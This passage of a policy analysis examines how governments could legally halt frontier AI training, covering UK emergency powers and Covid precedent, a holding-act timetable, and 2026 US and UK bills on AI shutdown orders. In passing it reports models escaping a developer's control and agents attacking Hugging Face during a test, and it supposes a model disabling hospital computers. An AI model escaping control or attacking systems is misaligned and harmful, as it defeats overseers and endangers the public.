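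These are ordinary regulatory powers, so the Commission doesn't need to declare an emergency to use them, and a restriction can last as long as the reasons for it do. National authorities can also order the withdrawal of AI systems in high-risk uses, though according to NEPIC, it is unclear how this would work against a system hosted outside the EU.

But the AI Act generally exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot order a training run to stop. It can cut off a company's access to European customers, and a company that expects this might decide that the run is no longer worth the cost.

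### The missing power over training

American lawyers had noticed the same gap. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists statutes that might help the government oversee AI, including export law and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. It concludes that a robust system would "almost certainly require new legislation". A complete halt would be even harder to support under the same statutes than oversight measures such as licensing and reporting, which were the paper's subject.

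The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, published a report on AI emergencies in September 2025. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the report's finding that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything". The centre wants an AI bill to include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

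Legally, this is too strong, because ministers could already make emergency regulations that order a company to hand over information or block a model in the UK. In practice, Shaffer Shane has a point, because he is thinking of action within hours and drafting such regulations from scratch would take longer. Many of the companies are also American, and might not obey a British order until their lawyers had argued about it.

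But the centre's proposals would not fill the gap over training. Shaffer Shane told TIME that preparing for emergencies means accepting that companies will deploy more dangerous models than one would like, so the powers he wants are mainly for dealing with the consequences. A British MP goes further in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), complaining that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" and proposing a power that would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres.

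### Why Britain used other laws for Covid

In March 2020, ministers could have used the Civil Contingencies Act but chose to base the lockdowns on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 instead. The 1984 Act lets a minister sign urgent regulations first and seek approval within 28 days, and it sets no limit on how long approved regulations last. The first English lockdown regulations, signed on 26 March 2020, were set to expire after six months. Covering six months under the Civil Contingencies Act would have taken seven sets of regulations.

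Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the problem did not count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act because the government had known about it early enough. Ministers also had a 1984 public health law that covered the restrictions, which made it harder to claim that emergency regulations were necessary. Critics suspected that ministers preferred the 1984 law because it gave Parliament less control. A Commons committee said later that year that the Civil Contingencies Act could have been a stopgap, giving MPs more time to examine the new coronavirus legislation.

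AI training has no equivalent of the 1984 Act, so ministers could show much more easily that they needed emergency regulations. But Rees-Mogg's reasoning about early knowledge would be awkward for them, because governments have heard warnings about frontier AI for years and a judge might ask why they hadn't already passed a law. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* doesn't expressly exclude emergencies that people saw coming, but ministers would have a better answer if a specific incident had just revealed a new danger.

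### Six days or five years

How long emergency powers are needed depends on the law that will replace them. The UK government introduced the Coronavirus Bill, which became an Act of more than 300 pages, on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. Most of its temporary provisions expired after two years, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. MPs approved them by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. The government let most of what remained lapse in March 2022.

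Over two years, a halt under an Act like this would need one Act and three votes, compared with 25 sets of emergency regulations. The Act also suggests that laws passed in a hurry can be misapplied. Police misunderstood the power it gave them over people who might be infectious, and the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong.

The EU AI Act took far longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 1,929 days after the proposal. A British government would need 65 sets of emergency regulations to cover that period.

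The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. The Coronavirus Act mostly gave temporary powers to existing bodies, or excused them from duties they could no longer meet. The AI Act created a new regulatory system across 27 countries, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced negotiators to write rules for a kind of model that the original proposal barely covered.

A holding act would be closer to the Coronavirus Act but much shorter. It would need a definition of the training it prohibits, a power to inspect data centres, penalties and an end date. It could leave out licensing, liability and the conditions for resuming training, which legislators would argue about longest. Unlike emergency regulations, it could also allow prison sentences of several years.

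### A timetable for the bridge

Suppose ministers halt training on 1 March 2027 and want the pause to last until the end of February 2029. The holding act in this example lasts one year, and both Houses can extend it once for another year.

| Step | Planned date | Deadline | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency order | 1 March 2027 | None | Companies keep training |
| Both Houses approve it | 4 March | 8 March | The halt ends that night |
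| Second emergency order | 24 March | 30 March | Companies can resume on 31 March |
| Both Houses approve it | 25 March | 30 March | Companies can resume on 31 March |
| Holding act becomes law | 20 April | 22 April | Ministers need a third order, or companies can resume on 23 April |
| Both Houses extend the holding act | March 2028 | 19 April 2028 | The halt ends after less than 14 months |
| Full AI law in force, with a working regulator | January 2029 | End of February 2029 | The pause ends with no rules for what follows |

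The dates assume that ministers lay the first order before Parliament on 2 March and the second on the day they make it. Parliament would probably be away for Easter from late March until about 12 April, which would leave nine working days to pass the holding act before the second order lapses. The Coronavirus Act passed in less time, but the government would be wise to publish the bill before Easter so that members could read it and companies could point out mistakes.

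Missing the first deadline would do the most political damage, because ministers would have to remake an order that Parliament had just failed to approve. If the holding act were late, the delay would be easier to cover, because a third order made on 22 April would last until 21 May. In the second month, ministers could still claim fairly easily that the need was urgent.

The House of Lords could disrupt this plan by blocking the bill, though it very rarely blocks emergency bills. If it did, the Commons could normally override it only after about a year. Meanwhile, the government would have to go back to monthly orders, each of which also needs the Lords' approval.

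If each of the two emergency orders and the later extension has a 98 percent chance of approval, and the holding act has a 90 percent chance of passing in time, the halt lasts two years with probability

0.98³ × 0.90 ≈ 0.85.

Renewing emergency orders for the whole two years has about a 60 percent chance of success at the same rate of approval. The holding act is still the better route if it has at least a 64 percent chance of passing. These figures assume the votes are independent, which they aren't, and ignore the option of a third order. A general election would strengthen the case for the holding act, because an Act stays in force while there is no House of Commons to approve regulations.

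The halt can last the full two years without the full AI law. If the law is late, the holding act can keep the halt going for another seven weeks, until 19 April 2029. After that, companies could train models of any size under the same rules as before the halt, unless Parliament extended it again. Extensions like that kept the American ban on fentanyl variants in force for years.

### What a ready-drafted bill would change

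Parliament could pass the Coronavirus Act in six days partly because officials had already written much of it. They had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016, and they adapted it when Covid arrived. Britain had prepared even more thoroughly for the Second World War. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes a "War Book" that told each government department what to do, along with emergency legislation designed to be reversible. Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 in a single day, with a one-year limit that it could extend. Mason says the government stopped maintaining a War Book in 2004.

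With a holding act already drafted, ministers could introduce it on 2 March, the day after the first order. If Parliament passed it by 12 March, the first order would still have 18 days to run. The government would not need a second order, and the Easter recess would no longer matter.

Chatham House makes a similar case for international agreements on AI emergencies. Governments could draft the texts now and leave disputes about enforcement and sovereignty until they have to approve them. That would save time, but governments would then have to settle the hardest disputes during an emergency. A domestic holding act raises fewer of these disputes, so it is a better candidate for drafting in advance.

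In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the British campaign group ControlAI drafted (UnHerd, 2026). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. A minister who needed a law quickly could still borrow from it, although government lawyers would want to check every definition first.

A draft can also go out of date, because better algorithms make any fixed limit on the size of training runs too high over time. The drafters could leave the limit blank until the bill is introduced and let a regulator lower it afterwards.

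A ready draft would save more time on the full AI law, but might still not save enough. For comparison, the British government published its plans for the Online Safety Act in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022. Parliament took 19 months to pass it, and the regulator, Ofcom, could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025, 17 months later. An AI bill that was ready on 1 March 2027 and moved through Parliament and into force at that pace would take effect in March 2030, a year after the two-year pause had ended. To meet the timetable, Parliament would have to pass the bill faster and bring the regulator's power to halt training into force on the day the bill became law. The slower rules on testing and licensing could follow.

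## How do the AI bills of 2026 say a halt would end?

Most of the AI bills and drafts of 2026 are about stopping a dangerous model, and they differ widely on how long a halt would last. In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would limit a halt to 90 days at a time, while the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has no time limit. A few proposals would instead pause AI development directly, without a government order, and most of those have no end date.

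None of the proposals was law by November 2026. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Both bills will die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

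On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development, but Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic has drafted a bill called the AEGIS Act, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described on 5 November as an early, private draft. California's shutdown power exists only as a recommendation. CalMatters reported that state legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

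In Britain, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, also proposed a shutdown power in NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. The government rejected a later version in the House of Lords.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who orders the halt | Expiry and renewal | Legislature's part | Court review | When activity can resume |
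|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July draft) | One company's running models; it does not list training | Secretary of Homeland Security | No expiry | Receives a report | Appeals court, if the company asks within 60 days | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use of a named model | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time, with no cap on renewals | Receives a copy within three days | Federal district court, once the order is final | When the developer meets the order's criteria or the imminent risk ends |
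| Anthropic's draft | A model's release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported | None reported | A judge decides before the halt begins | No rule reported |
| California's recommendations | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat | State officials | None reported | None reported | Company can seek an injunction | When the danger has passed |
| UK amendment NC12 | Data centres, and AI systems in public use | A government minister | No expiry | Report within seven days, then a debate | High Court can vary or cancel enforcement measures | After a review and repairs |
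| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced AI development nationwide | Congress, by passing the Act | No date | No further vote | Only a challenge to the Act | When a regulator is running and has set rules |
| US data-centre moratorium bill | New data centres | Congress, by passing the Act | No date | Must expressly end it | Only a challenge to the Act | When Congress ends it |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Superintelligence | Parliament, by passing the Act | Permanent ban | Would have to repeal it | Courts cannot annul an Act | Only after repeal |

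### Which proposals reach training

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order could require a company to stop running its model, cut off some or all of the model's users, or shut the model down. An order "may include" these actions, so the list is not exhaustive, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that an order may also stop a training run. But an order must respond to an incident that has already happened and be proportionate to it. It also binds only the company involved, and only if that company sells access to its model and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use would be outside the bill.

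The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have claimed this exemption for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Officials would have replied that a test has to take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left it.

The FRONTIER Act expressly covers a model's development, which should include training. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An order might therefore not cover a training run that is still below that figure or has not started. The bill closes part of this gap by extending each order to later models that the company trains largely on the outputs or weights of the halted one. Developers increasingly use one model to build the next, so this could cover much of their work.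 Halting a new model trained without using the halted one would still require a separate finding of danger.

Every order under the FRONTIER Act also has to name a developer and a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the bill's top tier contains roughly five companies. To halt frontier training across the industry, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue at least one order for each company, each with its own evidence. A company with a good safety record could fairly object that its model had caused no problems.

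Anthropic's draft bill may not cover training at all. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let the government block a model's release or use if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

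NC12 could stop training indirectly, because shutting down a data centre also stops any training running there. But a minister could use the power only after a system already available to the public or to essential services had helped to compromise a network. California's proposed shutdown power also applies to particular models. The state's separate power to cap recursive self-improvement is closer to a limit on training, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes that cap as covering both development and use.

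### Ninety days at a time

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed time limits of these proposals. The Secretary of Commerce can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. A final order can follow, and it lasts 90 days.

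These deadlines leave little room for delay. If the developer waits until day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the ruling comes on day 40, and the Secretary must issue the final order by day 45. A final order is valid only if the provisional one is still in force when the Secretary signs it. The Secretary also cannot make a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. A hearing that overran by a week could end the halt even if the Secretary had won, but the Secretary controls the hearing and would probably avoid this.

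The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Halting one model for two years would take a 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and seven 90-day renewals, for a total of 765 days. The Secretary would have to make a new finding for each renewal, but Congress would never vote. It would get a copy of each order within three days and a report every six months. This would be easier than holding 50 votes on 25 sets of British emergency regulations.

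The harder limit is the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Each renewal needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must also lift an order, wholly or in part, if lifting it would no longer create such a risk. That test favors a long halt because it depends on what would happen if the developer resumed, so the halt's success would not by itself remove the grounds for renewal. If the developer had repaired nothing after a year, the Secretary could renew the order in good faith.

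The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A developer that had repaired the fault would be entitled to its model back. This is sensible for an incident, but a pause is mostly about models that nobody has built, and the danger from those is hard to call impending.

Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order replaced it, so a company might wait up to 45 days for review. The federal district court in Washington could then strike down the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during that review unless the judge suspended it.

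The bill would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under this section. If the bill had been law in June 2026, and officials had relied on that ground to take Anthropic's two models offline, the export-control letter would have been unenforceable. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* suggests that Congress may want to take back some control from the executive, and notes that nothing obliges the Secretary to act, however alarming the reports. Passing the FRONTIER Act could therefore make a long halt by emergency powers harder, since the government would have only this one power and only one official could use it, though Congress could still pass a holding act.

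### Orders that could outlive their reason

A company under an AI Kill Switch order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The July draft provides no recourse for the company after that. It does not specify when the Secretary should lift an order, and it sets no later deadline for reviewing one.

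A company could argue that an order had stopped being proportionate once the fault was gone. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and perhaps sue over a refusal under general administrative law, but that would be a slow way to reopen a product. The draft requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so it could resume where it had left off if the order ended.

NC12 places stricter duties on ministers at the start of a halt but is vague about how it would end. A minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House, though neither House would need to vote. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. This condition is useful, but the amendment sets no deadline for completing the review. If officials closed premises or switched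 systems off themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already brought large data centres under regulation and let ministers give directions to regulated companies when a compromise of the company's systems threatened national security. One argument against such a clause is therefore that ministers hardly need a new "last-resort" power. But NC12 would have required operators to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, which a general power of direction does not achieve by itself.

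According to UA.News, California's bill would also let officials decide when the danger has passed, but they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order. An order would take effect before any court reviewed it.

Anthropic would reverse that sequence, so that the government had to persuade a judge before anything stopped. The company has an interest in this change because in June it lost the use of two models for 18 days under an order that no judge had approved. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in an October letter to Governor Newsom, the company also opposed requirements to build switches that turn off a whole model, and preferred measures such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. According to CNA, Charlie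 Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A judge is probably better placed than a minister to prevent orders from outlasting their reason, because a company can normally ask the court to lift an injunction when the facts change. However, a court order takes longer to obtain in the first place. If a swarm of AI agents were attacking hospitals, an hour spent drafting a court application would matter, though judges can grant urgent orders within a day.

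### Pauses that Congress would impose itself

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would not require an emergency, a renewal or a finding about any particular company. Unlike the emergency bills, it would also cover training runs that had not yet begun.

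The government would control when this condition was met. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces", and a president with that view could end the pause within months by opening a small agency with minimal rules. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by taking years to write the rules. Senators could also keep the agency from working properly. In 2011, a year after Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 44 senators vowed to block any director until Congress weakened the bureau. Without a director, the bureau could not fully supervise lenders other than banks. President Obama appointed a director during a disputed recess in January 2012, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013, three years after the bureau was created. A similar delay under a Sanders-Casar pause would leave lawyers arguing for years about whether the agency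 was operating.

The condition also concerns institutions rather than safety. It is fairly easy to check whether an agency has staff and rules, but nobody knows how to check that a system more capable than any existing one would remain under control. Sanders and Casar address the second problem with a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. After the pause, companies could resume training, but only of systems below that threshold. Developers might reasonably say that AI is close to the threshold, or that some models have already reached it, so the end of the pause could change very little for them.

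Sobel's bill would also ban superintelligence, with no end date. A British government with a majority in the Commons could repeal that ban at any time, so it might last only until the next election.

Repeal is much harder in the United States. The data-centre moratorium bill would keep its moratorium in place until Congress expressly ended it. That would normally take a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators could block repeal for as long as they voted together. The bill would also let companies go on training in existing data centres. A moratorium on construction slows the growth of frontier training over several years, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run next week.

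### By date, by condition or by vote

If a halt ends on a fixed date, nobody has to be trusted to decide when it ends. But legislators must choose the date before they know how the research will go. A halt that ends on 28 February 2029 whatever happens would end too soon if alignment turned out to take five years. Companies could also wait it out, because a developer would gain more from buying chips for 1 March than from proving that its next model is safe.

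If a halt ends when a condition is met, developers have a reason to meet it. A company that could resume training after passing a test of its security and control methods would spend money on passing. But it is hard to find a condition that is both meaningful and possible to verify. If the test is too hard, or the body that applies it has no money, the halt never ends. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by requiring each order to state its own criteria, since it is far easier for the Secretary to write criteria for repairing a particular fault than for solving alignment. This works because the halted model has a known fault, whereas criteria for future models would have to describe faults that nobody has seen.

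A vote lets elected people weigh things that no test can measure, such as how much risk a country will accept for a new medicine. It can also fail unintentionally, when two chambers disagree about details or spend their time on something else. Whether deadlock ends or preserves the halt depends on the law's default, and the data-centre moratorium and a British emergency order have opposite defaults. With a 60-vote threshold, 41 senators can keep an open-ended halt in force by blocking its repeal, or end an expiring one by blocking its renewal, whatever the majority wants.

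Deadlock may be less attractive if both sides lose something when a law expires. A discussion draft from June 2026, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have made its transparency and auditing rules expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Its freeze on the broadest state powers over AI would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Safety advocates would have lost the audits and companies would have lost their protection from state laws, so both would have had a reason to resume bargaining. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no such expiry clause in the bill that followed.

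When an ordinary halt with an end date lapses, only its supporters lose, so the companies can wait for it to end. A legislature could change this by giving the companies something that expires with the halt, such as protection from state laws or from some lawsuits.

### The case for a vote within two weeks

The Cato Institute worries that officials will invoke emergency powers over AI before there is a real emergency. It cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought this at least moderately likely. Frightened voters may let a governor do a great deal, so Cato wants legislators to agree on the rules before anyone is tempted to break them.

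Under Cato's proposal, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency. A spike in public anxiety or a warning from inside an AI company that no outsider had examined would not be enough. The findings might come from a technical body independent of the company involved in the incident. Cato also proposes a 14-day deadline for ratification, and would require a new vote and fresh evidence for each renewal.

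The argument for the vote is partly about legitimacy. A governor who has won a vote can defend a longer emergency with more authority, and legislators who voted for it are more likely to watch how officials use it. Cato also argues that governors may keep relying on emergency powers after a crisis has largely subsided, when the legislature can follow its normal process again. Courts used much the same reasoning against governors during the pandemic.

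These rules suit an incident well. If an AI system disrupts a power grid, engineers can establish within two weeks which system did it, whether it is still running and whether the company can stop it. A month later they can report on the repairs, and legislators can decide whether the remaining danger justifies another month. If there is no new evidence, the emergency is probably over.

The rules suit a long pause less well, because a halt that works prevents the incidents that would supply new evidence. Without incidents, the requirement would end the pause unless legislators also accepted other evidence, such as new tests on existing models, the state of alignment research or the discovery of a secret training run. But a government could always produce some report of this kind, so the requirement would then constrain it very little.

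The 14-day window is easier to defend, even for a pause. It requires one early vote, while attention is high and the facts are recent. It would cause trouble mainly where the legislature was out of session, as it usually is in Texas, unless the law also recalled its members. A vote every few weeks after that is harder to justify. Cato was thinking mainly of governors with sweeping powers over everyone, and a halt that binds a few companies needs less frequent checks. Cato doesn't specify how long each renewal should last, so a legislature could accept its principle and vote once a year.

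### A combined rule, tried on one case

A law could use a vote to confirm the halt, a condition to end it early and a date to make sure that somebody reconsiders it. One version would have four clauses:

1. The government can halt all training runs above a set size at once, but the order lapses after 14 days unless the legislature approves it.
2. Approval lasts 12 months. The legislature can extend it by 12 months at a time, and both chambers must vote on the same unamended text at least 30 days before the halt expires.
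3. The halt ends early for any developer that passes tests set out in the law, as judged by an independent panel. A developer can appeal to a court against the panel's decision.
4. If the halt lapses, a developer must give 60 days' notice before it starts or resumes a run above the limit, and it can give this notice only after the lapse.

The requirement for an unamended text is a response to the lapse of American surveillance powers in 2020, when both chambers voted for renewal but never passed the same bill. With the notice period, companies could no longer restart immediately after a missed vote. In the United States, the president would have to sign each approval, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot change legal rights by a resolution that bypasses the president. British law has no such restriction.

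Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a model escapes from a test and disables hospital computers in several cities. By June its developer has repaired the fault. There are no more incidents, but in the autumn independent researchers report that they still cannot show the next generation of models would stay under control.

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would shut down the model that escaped. The developer could ask for reconsideration until 3 March and go to court until 30 April. Its competitors would go on training. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last until 15 April and a final one until 14 July at the latest. Once the developer had made its repairs in June, the Secretary would probably have to lift the order. In both cases the government would have dealt with the incident, and the researchers' report would have no effect.

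Under the combined rule, the government halts every large run on 1 March 2027. The legislature approves the halt on 12 March, so it lasts until 11 March 2028. The first developer applies to the panel in June and fails, because it has repaired one fault but cannot pass the tests for control. In February 2028 the legislature votes on an extension. If it extends the halt, training stays stopped until March 2029, and a two-year pause will have taken two votes.

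If the chambers cannot agree, the halt lapses on 11 March 2028. A developer that gives notice the next day can start training on 11 May, about 14 months after the first order. The legislature has those 60 days to pass a new law. Someone who thinks a two-year pause is essential would still consider this a failure, but legislators would know that training could resume if they did not act, and no company could finish a half-trained model over a weekend while they were still debating.

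The panel is the weakest part of the scheme. It will in effect decide how long the pause lasts if the law sets vague tests, and both sides will fight over its members, but if the tests are precise, developers may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them also depend on the companies for work or access. Rif Saurous, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. California's expert group suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. The panel would need at least that much protection, because its decision to end a halt would be worth billions of dollars to each developer.
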